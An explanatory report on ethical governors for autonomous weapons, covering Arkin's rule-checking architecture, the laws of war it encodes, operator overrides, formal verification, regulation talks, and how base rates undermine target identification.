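# Ethical governors and collateral-damage limits in autonomous weapons

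## What an ethical governor is and which rules it enforces

An ethical governor is a software component that checks an autonomous weapon's proposed attack against encoded rules, then permits, changes or blocks the attack. Some of the rules come from the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, which binds every side in a war. Others come from the rules of engagement, the orders that set when and how a force may fire in a given mission. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, built the best-known governor with his colleagues in the late 2000s and ran it in simulation.

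In one simulated scene, an uncrewed aircraft with missiles and two 500-pound bombs patrols a zone where its orders allow it to attack. It detects a small convoy of enemy vehicles. A hospital is close by to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north, and a stationary taxi to the south. By default, the aircraft's control software attacks any enemy target it has identified. The governor sits between that software and the weapons. It must check whether the rules allow an attack on the convoy at all, exclude any strike that would damage the hospital, and keep the expected harm to the people in the apartments and the taxi within a limit. If no available strike meets those conditions, it must block the attack.

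A mixed scene is a place where military targets and civilians or protected sites lie within reach of the same weapon. Attacking a military target there risks collateral damage, meaning incidental death or injury of civilians or damage to civilian property. The law limits collateral damage but does not ban it, so a list of forbidden places is not enough for a governor.

### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone whose remote pilot chooses the target and fires is not autonomous, and some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

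*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, describes how autonomous weapons work. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, speed or radar reflections. The weapon applies force when the readings match a stored target profile, for example the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore cannot know in advance exactly what the weapon will strike, or when or where. Mines fit this description, as do some loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) and the close-in guns that warships use against incoming missiles. A weapon that only navigates autonomously does not fit it.

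According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. The task of Arkin's aircraft is harder because it flies over inhabited areas and finds its own targets. Activists say that drones capable of this have already carried out strikes in some conflicts, though the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that they have not been widely deployed. It is often unclear from public information how much a human was involved in a particular strike.

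### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The central rules appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts the core duties below as binding customary law.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Article 48 sets out the general rule, article 51 applies it to people, and article 52 applies it to objects. In the convoy scene, the enemy's military vehicles are lawful targets, but the taxi is not.

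The proportionality rule in article 51 forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". If bombing two supply trucks would probably bring down the apartment building and kill forty residents, the attack would almost certainly be unlawful, even though the trucks remain a lawful target. The article gives no number and no rate of exchange between lives and military advantage. The test is what the attacker could expect at the time, so a death that nobody could have foreseen does not make an attack disproportionate, and a reckless attack is not excused because it happened to do little harm.

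Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm, call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. If the convoy will have moved past the hospital in ten minutes, and the commander can wait that long without losing it, the commander should wait. An attack can pass the proportionality test and still breach article 57 if the attacker ignored a feasible way of doing less harm.

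Rules of engagement are often stricter than the law of armed conflict. A commander may forbid fire outside a marked zone or near any inhabited building, even where the law would allow it. Rules of engagement can also require an attack, which the law never does. Arkin's governor therefore has two kinds of constraint. Prohibitions come from the law or the rules of engagement, and obligations come only from the rules of engagement.

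Lawyers dispute how far a machine can apply these rules. The ICRC holds that the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must determine whether it is lawful, and that they cannot delegate this to a machine. With an autonomous weapon, they must assess in advance every strike it might make, across the whole area and period in which it is active. On this view, a governor is at most an extra safeguard in an operation that a human has already found lawful, and its approval of a strike has no legal weight. Arkin's design partly addresses this, because the governor permits force only while a human has authorised it and someone has accepted responsibility. But the human authorises a mission and kinds of target before anyone knows about the hospital, the apartments and the taxi around this convoy.

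### How a site loses protection

Article 52 sets a two-part test for a military objective. The object must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank meets the first part by its nature, and a school meets it by use if soldiers turn it into a barracks. The school stops meeting it when the soldiers leave, unless they intend to come back. If there is doubt about a building that normally serves civilians, such as a house or a school, the attacker must presume it is still civilian.

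Hospitals have stronger protection. Under article 19 of the Fourth Geneva Convention and article 13 of Additional Protocol I, a civilian hospital loses it only if someone uses the hospital, outside its humanitarian function, for acts harmful to the enemy, such as firing from the roof. Treating wounded soldiers does not count as a harmful act. Even after a hospital is misused, the attacker must first give a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and may attack only if the warning is ignored. The rules on proportionality and precautions still protect the patients and staff inside. The hospital rule in Arkin's prototype applies the ban in article 18 of the Fourth Convention without the exception in article 19. This makes the rule stricter than the law, and means the software doesn't have to determine what people are doing inside the building.

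A person's status can also change. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight.

A stored label can therefore go out of date after someone activates a weapon but before it strikes. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to purely civilian use before the attack. A target profile built on the bus's appearance would match it equally well in both periods. Missiles, tanks and warships pose much less of a problem because they are military by nature.

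### Arkin's project

The governor came out of a three-year project at Georgia Tech that the US Army Research Office funded from 2006. According to Arkin's final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), the project aimed to gauge opinion on lethal robots and to embed an ethical code in a robot's controller so that the robot would comply with the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

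The group ran an online survey that closed in October 2007. Of the respondents, 56 percent opposed letting an autonomous robot take human life, and 66 percent wanted robots held to higher ethical standards than soldiers. Their main concern was the risk to civilian lives. Fifty-nine percent thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical, which is close to the governor's power to block an attack. The typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties with a favourable view of robots, so the figures are a poor guide to public opinion.

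The technical reports followed between 2007 and 2009. The two from 2007 covered the survey and the overall architecture. Three from 2009 covered the governor, an advisory system that makes operators acknowledge their responsibility before a mission, and an "ethical adaptor" that changes the robot's later behaviour after an unethical act. The governor is the last check in this architecture and stops an unlawful attack after the control software has proposed it. Arkin also recommended building ethical limits into the control software from the start, but his group left them out of the convoy demonstration so that only the governor would prevent unlawful attacks.

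Arkin and his colleagues took the name from James Watt's governor for the steam engine, a pair of spinning weights that reduce the flow of steam as the engine speeds up, keeping it within safe bounds. The analogy is imperfect because Watt's device responds directly to the speed it limits, whereas an ethical governor depends on other systems for information about who and what is on the ground.

Arkin hoped for robots that could "perhaps act more humanely than humans do under highly stressful conditions". He wanted autonomous weapons to cause fewer civilian deaths than human soldiers do.

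### Where regulation stands

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons as a class. Many states have banned anti-personnel mines, which the ICRC regards as an unsophisticated kind of autonomous weapon, and existing humanitarian law applies to other autonomous weapons. States are discussing more specific rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text.

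From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) drafted elements for a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems. The group's *Rolling Text* (2025), a working draft, characterised such a system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if a human sets the parameters of the target. Under this wording, a weapon with a governor would still be autonomous, however many limits its programmers had given it. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. According to the ICRC, the July draft of that report would forbid the use of such weapons where nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires, and would require testing in realistic and variable environments.

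The convention's review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, then had to decide what to do with this work. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on new rules, and around 100 countries supported binding ones, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The United States preferred guidelines, arguing that international law already provides a framework. Before the meeting, it had proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia had not publicly declared a position beforehand but had resisted a binding agreement in the past. During the week, its objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal sessions. Britain, Germany and France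 suggested negotiating an instrument while leaving open whether it would be legally binding.

The result came closest to that last proposal. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. A month earlier, 163 states had called for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly.

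The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and those that target people. It would restrict all others to targets that are military objects by nature, limit how long and over how large an area they operate, require effective human supervision, and keep them out of places where civilians or civilian objects are present. Under such a treaty, an ethical governor would have little use in a scene that mixes military and civilian objects. The convoy might qualify as military by nature, but the presence of the hospital, the apartments or the taxi would be enough to rule out sending an autonomous weapon there. Arkin's simulated aircraft was also authorized to attack soldiers on foot, which the ban on targeting people would prohibit.

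US policy is more permissive. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review when the military need is urgent. Developers must also show through realistic testing that a weapon works as intended against an enemy who adapts to it. The directive does not require any particular safeguard inside the weapon, so a developer could present an ethical governor when seeking approval but does not have to build one.

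## How the governor permits or blocks an attack

Arkin and his colleagues designed their governor as an add-on that intervenes only when the robot's control software proposes lethal force. That software doesn't need its own ethical rules, so an engineer could add the same governor to a robot with a much simpler controller. The 2009 prototype ran in MissionLab, a Georgia Tech laboratory's program for planning and simulating robot missions.

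Let U be the set of unethical lethal responses the aircraft could make in a given situation. The design's one formal requirement is that every response ρ the aircraft executes must satisfy ρ ∉ U. If the control software proposes a response in U, the governor replaces it with the null response ∅ ("do nothing"), and the aircraft carries on with its mission. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, a later account of the same work by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, describes a governor that can also substitute an acceptable alternative.

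The governor tests each response against encoded rules, because nobody has a complete list of the unethical attacks in U to check it against. Other software supplies the description of the scene that the governor uses in this test. The aircraft can still carry out an unethical attack if the rules leave something out or the description is wrong.

### From proposal to verdict

A proposed attack goes first to the evidence generator, along with sensor data, information about the target, the mission's geographical limits and any outside intelligence. The generator turns these into logical assertions, which are short statements such as "target near a medical facility" or "target within kill zone" (an area where the mission orders allow attacks). It posts the assertions on the evidence blackboard, a shared store that the rest of the governor reads. It recomputes them each time the control software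 sends a new response, so the governor does not rely on outdated information, such as a convoy's position one cycle earlier.

The constraint marshaller then fetches the active rules from memory and passes them to the constraint interpreter. The interpreter matches the assertions to the conditions in each rule and determines whether the rule is true. In the prototype, the interpreter was a logic engine written in Lisp, but the design would work with a more sophisticated engine.

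The last component is the lethality permitter, which commands must pass through to reach the aircraft's actuators. If the interpreter sends it a suppression message, the permitter removes the lethal command. If the rules allow an attack, a collateral damage estimator looks for an acceptable way to carry it out before the permitter lets the lethal command through.

Turning the scene into assertions discards information. The perception system attaches a certainty value to each label, but once that value passes the required threshold, the blackboard records only that the target is identified. The interpreter then treats a target that barely passed the same as one whose identification is almost certain.

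### How the governor stores its rules

Each rule is a record with seven fields. The table shows six of them for the rule on cultural property.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Active | Yes |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Ban on attacking cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
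| Logical form | Target identified AND target near a cultural landmark |

The seventh field, the classification, places the rule in a category such as discrimination or proportionality and determines when the interpreter applies it. The type, the active flag and the logical form determine whether the governor allows or blocks an attack, and the origin and the descriptions let the operator read why.

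The governor stores its rules in two databases. Long-term memory holds the laws of war, which apply on every mission, and changing them requires two-key permission. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission. Because the law never requires an attack, all the obligations are in short-term memory, alongside any prohibitions specific to the mission.

The prototype used propositional logic, which combines true-or-false statements with words such as "and" and "not". The original design also allowed for deontic logic, which has operators for permission, obligation and prohibition. Arkin and colleagues later argued that military rules do not need deontic logic, because the laws of war and the rules of engagement state fairly clearly what they require or forbid. That is true of a ban on firing outside a marked zone, but much less true of a ban on "excessive" harm or a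 duty to take "feasible" precautions, since neither word translates into a fixed condition.

### The order of the checks

The algorithm runs only while a human has authorised lethal force, military necessity exists and someone has accepted responsibility. It then applies four checks in order:

1. The perception system must have identified the target with enough certainty.
2. Every active prohibition must be false.
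3. At least one active obligation must be true.
4. The collateral damage estimator must find a weapon and a release point that keep the expected harm acceptable for a target of that importance.

If any check fails, the aircraft does not attack. The 2009 pseudocode left out the branch for a failure at the fourth check, although the prototype did block attacks in that case. Arkin and colleagues added the branch to the later version. If an enemy has surrendered or is wounded, the governor reclassifies that person as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner. This works only if the sensors can recognise a surrender or a wound.

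The third check makes the governor stricter than a filter that blocks only unlawful attacks. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue that lethal force requires more than permission. They want a human to state in advance exactly what the aircraft must attack, partly because this makes it easier to say who is responsible. In the convoy scene, the relevant obligation is "Enemy convoys must be engaged". If the orders listed convoys, tanks and groups of soldiers but not radar trucks, the governor would block an attack on a lone enemy radar truck even if the law allowed it.

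Obligations also remove the discretion not to attack. A pilot may decide to let a lawful target go, but once all four checks succeed, the governor permits the attack and the aircraft fires unless a human stops it.

### The cemetery scenario

In a second simulated scene, the same aircraft finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The scene is loosely based on a September 2006 Associated Press report that the US military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The control software identifies the soldiers and proposes a strike.

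The evidence generator posts four relevant assertions: the target is identified, is a group of soldiers, is within the kill zone, and is near a cultural landmark. The marshaller fetches the active rules, which include prohibitions on attacking outside the mission boundaries and on attacking cultural property or civilian hospitals. The boundary rule is false because the soldiers are in the kill zone, and the hospital rule is false because the only hospital on the map is in the other kill zone. But both conditions of the cultural-property rule are true, so that rule is true and the second check fails.

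The interpreter sends a suppression message to the permitter, which cancels the strike, and the aircraft resumes its patrol. The governor also reports the blocked attack and the rule responsible to the aircraft's planning software, which can then replan and inform the human commander. The governor blocks the attack without checking the obligations or estimating the harm, so it would still block it if the soldiers included a senior general or if no civilians were nearby.

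The law is less strict than the rule. The rule's full description forbids attacks on cultural property, but its logical form forbids attacks on anything near a cultural landmark. Under the law, soldiers standing in a graveyard remain lawful targets, although the attacker must take precautions and weigh the likely harm to mourners and the site. Most cemeteries are ordinary civilian objects, and only some have the special protection that treaties give to cultural property. The designers added the extra restrictions when they turned the law into logic, yet the rule's listed origin is still "laws of war".

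### Proximity and predicted damage

In the convoy scene the hospital is close to the target, but the interpreter finds no violation of the hospital rule when it first checks the prohibitions. The rule matters only when the estimator considers a particular weapon and release point, and it excludes any release point from which the predicted structural damage would reach the hospital. A convoy beside a hospital can therefore be a permissible target, while the same convoy beside a cemetery cannot, even though hospitals have stronger legal protection than most cemeteries.

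A yes-or-no proximity rule has practical advantages. It needs only the target's position and a map of protected sites. Because it does not use predicted blast damage, errors in weapon data cannot affect the result. The rule is also easy to explain to an operator, and the target's military value cannot override it.

But someone has to choose the distance. With a 300-metre limit, the governor would block any attack on a convoy 299 metres from a monument, but the rule would give the monument no protection if the convoy were 301 metres away. The rule also ignores the choice of weapon, so it can block machine-gun fire that would leave a building intact and allow a bomb that would damage it. The prototype's 500-pound bomb had a hypothetical structural damage radius of 500 feet. With a proximity limit of 400 feet, the governor could allow that bomb against a target 450 feet from a mosque, and the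 blast could damage the mosque. Testing every site for both proximity and predicted damage would stop the governor from allowing the bomb in this case, but it would also block more attacks that are lawful.

An enemy who learned of a proximity rule would have a reason to park beside monuments, even though using protected sites as a shield is unlawful. A damage rule gives the enemy less reason to do this because it still allows a careful attack with a smaller weapon.

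### The responsibility advisor

Arkin and colleagues call their pre-mission advisory system the responsibility advisor. It takes the operator through five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, a military identity number and the date of their latest training, and the advisor checks these with a server.
2. The operator selects a mission that a commander has already approved.
3. The advisor shows the mission's obligations one at a time in plain language, along with related cases from the news, and the operator acknowledges each one.
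4. The advisor shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts those too.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission, and the advisor passes the rules to the governor.

Arkin and colleagues assign responsibility to the operator, but also to whoever writes the rules of engagement, whoever translates them into a form the machine can use, and the developer who adds a constraint. If the cultural-property rule had been too weak instead of too strict, the translator would share the blame for the resulting deaths.

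The group tested the advisor by having an experimenter play a naive user in two scenarios. One was the cemetery. The other came from a video in which an Apache helicopter crew shot three men planting a bomb, and the pilot was then told to kill the one who was only wounded. The advisor displayed the relevant rules in both cases. This confirmed that the software retrieved the right text, but not that reading it would make operators follow the law more closely, which the group was still investigating.

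The advisor was partly an answer to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who had argued that fully autonomous weapons are unethical because someone must be responsible for a war crime, and it would be unjust to blame the commander for what the machine did. Arkin and colleagues replied that responsibility becomes clear if people explicitly accept it at each stage. They also excluded learning systems such as neural networks from the ethical components, so that an operator could inspect the rules in advance and the rules would not change during a mission.

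Their reply shows who has agreed to take the blame, but Sparrow's objection is about whether blaming them is fair. Operators still accept responsibility before they know what will surround each target. Inspecting the rules gives them some control over the outcome, but not over whether a sensor mistakes a bus for a military truck.

### Overrides

The operator can permit an attack that the governor has blocked, or block one that it has permitted. The design combines the governor's decision with the operator's override setting using an exclusive-or operation, so an override always reverses the decision.

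| Governor's verdict | Operator's override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | Off | Cannot fire |
| Do not fire | On | Can fire |
| Fire | Off | Can fire |
| Fire | On | Cannot fire |

A single operator can stop an attack immediately, without first reading an explanation. Arkin told the magazine Communications of the ACM that this control is "like a big red button" for not shooting.

Two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, must each send a separate coded authorisation to force an attack that the governor has blocked. The operator sees every prohibition the attack would violate, with an explanation, and must tick each one off. The system then notifies higher authorities and sends a record to legal counsel in the US military and to international authorities. Arkin told the magazine that he hoped the prospect of legal review would discourage illegal attacks.

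Arkin and colleagues consider an overridden machine an extension of the soldier rather than an autonomous robot, so the people who ordered the override accept full responsibility for what follows. The governor still monitors its rules and displays a warning before the operator can fire.

The exclusive-or rule has a weakness if an override stays on while the scene changes. Suppose the operator presses the red button to stop an approved attack, and on the next cycle the governor also decides against firing. The override, still on, would then change "do not fire" to "can fire". A safe system would have to store the order to stop separately from the order to fire, so that the order to stop always prevails.

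Arkin and colleagues justify the power to force an attack with an argument from the political philosopher Michael Walzer. He held that leaders may break the laws of war only when they face an "imminent catastrophe", and must bear the guilt if they do. The law of armed conflict has no such general exception, so two people's approval cannot make an unlawful attack lawful. The group did not generally recommend this override and suggested that it might be wise to leave it out. They reasoned that without it the system could err only by not firing, but a governor that has misidentified a target can approve an unlawful attack without any override.

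Two officers might override the cemetery rule to carry out a lawful attack, and the screen would still warn them that they were violating the laws of war. Operators who often see such warnings for lawful attacks may stop taking them seriously.

The system can also disable its own weapons during a mission. After each strike, the ethical adaptor compares the observed harm to civilians and their property with the harm the governor predicted. If the harm is much worse than predicted, the adaptor increases a number that Arkin and colleagues call guilt, though they do not claim that the robot feels anything. As this number rises, the adaptor disables weapons, starting with the most destructive. When the number reaches its maximum, all weapons stay disabled until humans have reviewed the mission, unless an operator overrides the adaptor. Because the adaptor responds only to harm already done, it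 cannot prevent the first mistake.

### Governors after Arkin

Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, credit Arkin's group with the first implementation of explicit ethical reasoning in a machine. They also survey several later systems, most of them civilian. Arkin later adapted the governor to healthcare with Jaeeun Shim. People with Parkinson's disease often lose control of their facial muscles, which can lead caregivers to misread them. Unlike the military governor, which would only block an attack, the healthcare governor looks for cues such as raised voices and then has a robot speak or gesture to ease the conversation.

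Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a governor that simulates the outcome of each action available to a robot. It scores each outcome by how close people and the robot each come to danger and how near the robot gets to its goal. The robot then takes the action with the highest score, which may mean leaving its task to intercept a person walking into danger.

In Arkin's design, not firing is a safe default because a weapon can nearly always hold its fire. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues built a governor for civilian unmanned aircraft, which may have no harmless option in an emergency. A governor that blocked every harmful plan could therefore leave the aircraft with no plan to follow.

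Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, therefore rank harms and have the aircraft choose the least bad plan. In one example, its brakes fail as it lines up on a runway. They rank damage to the aircraft itself as least serious (1), followed by hitting airport equipment (2), hitting a person (3) and hitting a manned aircraft (4). Turning left risks harms 1 and 2 because runway lights are on that side. Turning right risks 1 and 3 because a member of staff has strayed there. Continuing straight risks 4. The software compares the worst harm in each plan and chooses to turn left. If two plans had the same worst harm, it would compare how many harms of each rank they involved.

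This ranking is also crude because it records whether a plan risks a harm but not how likely or severe the harm is, so breaking one runway light counts the same as destroying a whole row. The researchers wrote the list of routes and risks for each scenario by hand, so the software did not have to work out who was standing to the right of the runway.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a more general system for checking whether AI agents comply with the law as they act. For military systems, a legal officer would review the rules of engagement and the mission plan as executable clauses. A component called a legal interlock would test each action against those clauses before the machine acts, then allow it, deny it or escalate it to a named commander. Arkin's governor notifies the operator after blocking an attack, but it has no option to refer a doubtful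 case to a human for a decision.

Under the proposal, a dedicated chip on the aircraft would apply the clauses even if the radio link were lost, and the aircraft's authority would expire outside the area, time and target types set before launch. For some kinds of attack, several officers' interlocks would all have to permit it. The system would record which officer is accountable for each machine. Australian defence policy already requires that officer to be identified.

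Blycha and colleagues use a search-and-rescue drone in a fictional exercise as their worked example and leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. They also list empirical validation as an open question. Their interlock would reject intelligence that fails a check of its origin or integrity, which would catch tampering but not accidental sensor errors.

### What formal verification proves

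Formal verification uses mathematical methods to prove that a program has a stated property. Model checking, one such method, searches every possible run of a program for one that violates the property. If it finds one, the engineers can see exactly how the failure happens. Checking every run gives stronger evidence than ordinary testing, which covers only the cases somebody thought to try.

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) used formal verification to show that their aircraft software always chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". A belief here is a stored statement about the world, such as "the brakes have failed". The software chooses a plan that breaks one of its ethical principles only when its other options rank as worse.

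An engineer could try to prove that Arkin's permitter never passes a lethal command unless every active prohibition is false and at least one obligation is true. With 20 true-or-false assertions, a computer could easily check all 2^20, or about a million, combinations. The weapon search would be harder to verify because it involves distances and estimated casualties.

The method depends on how engineers write the software. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) says the decision-making part should use explicit symbols and rules that people can inspect. For less transparent AI, it suggests monitoring the system while it runs. Winfield's robot scored its options with numbers, so *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) had to recast the scoring as logical comparisons of how bad each outcome was and whether it affected a human or a robot.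 *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) adds that model checkers could not keep up in real time as a drone's range of activities grew.

A proof also cannot show that the property being checked is the right one. In *Specifying Agent Ethics* (2024), Dennis and Fisher argue that asking stakeholders for their values does not guarantee that an ethical system is correct, and that some ethical dilemmas have no agreed solution. A model checker could confirm that Arkin's governor always obeys the cultural-property rule without revealing that the rule is stricter than the law.

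A proof also does not show that the beliefs are true. Dennis and Fisher propose separating the component that makes the ethical decision from the components that supply its evidence, so that engineers can verify the decision on its own. Engineers would still have to establish the accuracy of the evidence separately. For example, the perception system might label a wedding party as a group of enemy soldiers and report no protected site nearby. If the orders require attacks on such groups and the estimator counts no civilians, a fully verified governor would permit the attack, and the proof would still be valid.

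## How targets are identified, and what simulations assume about it

Target identification means deciding what an object or person is and whether an attacker may lawfully strike it. In Arkin's design, most of this work happens before the governor applies any rules. For each object that matters to a decision, the perception system supplies a pair (p, λ), where p is a label, such as "combatant" or "noncombatant", and λ is the system's confidence in that label. The governor may act on the label only if λ reaches a threshold, τ.

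### Labels, certainty values and thresholds

Planners set the thresholds before a mission, with a separate τ for each kind of label. If τ for "combatant" is 0.95 and the perception system reports (combatant, 0.90) for a man on a roof, the governor will not allow an attack on him. Arkin and colleagues suggested that the aircraft could then change its behaviour to increase the system's certainty. It might, for instance, circle the building to check whether the man is holding a rifle or a broom.

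Separate thresholds are useful because some labeling mistakes do more harm than others. An aircraft that labels a civilian as a combatant may kill that person, but one that wrongly labels a soldier as surrendering only loses a target. A careful planner would therefore require high certainty for "combatant" and accept much less for "surrendering". Arkin and colleagues gave no values for τ when they described the prototype.

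The law gives no number either. According to the Case Matrix Network, a legal database on international crimes, the judges who tried the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić held that a person of doubtful status counts as a civilian. But to convict an attacker, the prosecution must show that a reasonable person in the same circumstances could not have believed the victim was a combatant. A planner who applied the presumption of civilian status strictly would set τ close to 1, while one who wanted only to avoid a conviction might set it much lower.

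The arrangement depends on λ being accurate. Arkin and colleagues called accurate target identification, with a sound measure of uncertainty, a major assumption of their research. They believed that engineers would eventually achieve it despite the confusion of battle. They did not specify how the software should combine sensor readings with outside intelligence, and said only that the method would probably be probabilistic.

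That choice affects who gets attacked. If camera footage and an informant's report independently suggest that fighters are using a house, together they justify much more confidence than either does alone. But if the report instead comes from an analyst who watched the same footage, it adds almost nothing, and a program that treats the two as independent would still raise λ sharply.

The 2009 demonstrations did not test any of this, because the governor started work only after the aircraft had confidently identified its target. The scenarios also supplied other facts to the software. The convoy scene specified where the hospital was, that the apartment building was heavily populated, and that the stationary vehicle to the south was a taxi. The cemetery scene specified that the people at the funeral were enemy soldiers.

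A real aircraft would need a source for each of these facts. A map might show the hospital, but not a clinic that opened in a school last week. The number of people in the apartments depends on the time of day and on how many families have fled. A taxi may look like any other car from several kilometres away, and the expected harm depends on whether anyone is inside.

### Why an accurate classifier can still be wrong about most targets

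A hypothetical town square holds 200 people, of whom 5 are fighters and 195 are civilians. The aircraft's classifier is right 95 percent of the time on each group. On average, it correctly identifies 4.75 of the fighters (0.95 × 5) and wrongly identifies 9.75 of the civilians as fighters (0.05 × 195). About two thirds of the 14.5 people it identifies as fighters are therefore civilians.

The result follows from the base rate, the share of fighters in the scene. Civilians so outnumber fighters that misreading 5 percent of them produces more flags than all the fighters do. If the classifier correctly identified 99 percent of civilians and still 95 percent of fighters, it would wrongly flag 1.95 civilians on average, and 71 percent of its flags would be right. Better detection of fighters would hardly help. A classifier that found all 5 fighters but still misread 5 percent of civilians would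 be right in only 34 percent of its flags.

The same problem affects the certainty value. A classifier is well calibrated if its certainty matches how often it is right, so that 95 percent of the people it labels as fighters with λ = 0.95 are fighters. But calibration holds only for the mix of people in the data used to calibrate the classifier. If half of those people were fighters, λ = 0.95 means that the evidence favours "fighter" by 19 to 1. In the square, civilians outnumber fighters by 39 to 1, so the odds that a flagged person is a fighter are 19 to 39, or again 33 percent.

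In general, if λ was correct for balanced data and a share π of the people in the actual scene are fighters, the corrected certainty is:

λ′ = λπ / (λπ + (1 − λ)(1 − π))

In the square, π is 5/200, or 0.025, which gives these results:

| Certainty value calibrated on balanced data | Actual chance that the person is a fighter |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 19% |
| 0.95 | 33% |
| 0.99 | 72% |
| 0.999 | 96% |

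A planner who wanted 95 percent certainty in the square would have to set τ at about 0.9987. Engineers would need to test the classifier on thousands of civilians to know whether its certainty values were reliable at that level.

Correcting the reading λ requires an estimate of π, the proportion of people in the area who are soldiers, and π changes as the aircraft moves. In a barracks yard with 195 soldiers and 5 civilian cooks, the same reading of 0.95 would mean a 99.9 percent chance that the person was a soldier. A planner who sets one threshold τ for the whole mission therefore accepts a tiny risk of mistaking a civilian for a soldier over the barracks and a very large one over the square.

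A second look can help. If the classifier's errors on the second look are independent of those on the first, it has a 1 in 400 chance of flagging a given civilian both times. It would then flag about 4.5 fighters and 0.5 civilians twice, and 90 percent of those double flags would be right. But errors are often not independent. A farmer carrying a long-handled tool may look like a man with a rifle from every angle. If the classifier misreads the same civilians each time, the share of correct flags stays at 33 percent.

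Base rates are less of a problem for tanks and warships because few civilian objects look like them, and so a good classifier makes few false alarms. The problem is worst for people and for vehicles, such as vans and pickup trucks, that both fighters and civilians use.

### Three grades of simulated perception

Anyone who tests a governor in simulation has to decide how the simulated weapon will perceive the scene. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes a test system for autonomous machines in which the simulator can give a drone perfect labels or labels with programmed errors. The drone can also run its own recognition software on photorealistic images of the simulated scene. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the work.

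With perfect labels, or ground-truth perception, the simulator gives the drone the correct identity of every object. If the governor then approves a strike that would hit a hospital, the rules or the harm calculation must be at fault. Testers can also run thousands of scenes with little computing power, because the computer does not have to draw or analyse images. But these tests cannot measure how often the weapon would mistake a civilian for a fighter, because they make that mistake impossible. The 2009 convoy and cemetery scenes were in effect tests of this kind.

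Testers can program errors into a simulation to measure how bad information affects the governor's decisions. They might relabel 5 percent of civilians as fighters, move a hospital 100 metres on the map, or remove half the people from a building, and then count how many more unlawful strikes the governor approves. Such a test could show, for example, that a governor still works well with errors in position but fails badly if λ is too high. Because the testers choose the errors, the test cannot show which ones real sensors would make or how often.

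Whether errors occur together matters as much as how often they occur. Ten wedding guests might fire rifles into the air in celebration. If the simulator gives each guest an independent 5 percent chance of being mislabelled as a fighter, the chance that all ten are mislabelled is about 1 in 10 trillion. But a real classifier might mislabel all ten for the same reason, because it learned that people who fire rifles in a group are fighters. If that happened at 5 percent of such weddings and no guests were mislabelled at the others, the error rate per guest would still be 5 percent, but the weapon would attack whole wedding parties far more often than the simulation predicted.

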